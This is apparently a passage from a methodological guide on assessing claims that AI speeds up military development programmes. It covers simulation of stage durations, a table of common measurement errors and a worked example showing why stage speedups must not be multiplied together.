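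The extreme figures are less likely than the central one because they require every stage to go well or every stage to go badly. A computer can produce a more realistic range by picking a random duration for each stage and repeating this thousands of times. A force could check the drone estimate within weeks by timing its next few updates. The missile estimate will be uncertain for years, so the evaluator should publish the assumptions and replace them with real dates as they come in.

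### Common errors and their signs

| Error | Sign in a published claim |
|---|---|
| Counting output instead of time | The gain is in designs, lines of code or completed tasks |
| Relying on users' impressions | There is a large gain but no dated records |
| Using different clocks for the two cases | The AI project starts at the first simulation, the older one at the stated need |
| Comparing with a vague norm | The claim is "faster than usual", with no named programme |
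| Crediting AI with every change | The project also had a new factory method, contract or priority |
| Leaving out failures | The comparison covers only weapons that reached service |
| Treating an unclear result as no effect | There is a "no significant difference" but no range |
| Using an old test for a new model | The claim does not name the models or give their dates |
| Multiplying the gains of separate stages | The end-to-end figure is larger than the gain in any single stage |

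If AI makes design five times faster and testing three times faster, the combined speedup for the two stages must fall between three and five. A reported 15-fold uplift is therefore easy to recognize as the error of multiplying the two speedups. If the stages originally took equal time, the combined speedup is 3.75. Adding a factory stage that AI does not speed up would lower it further.
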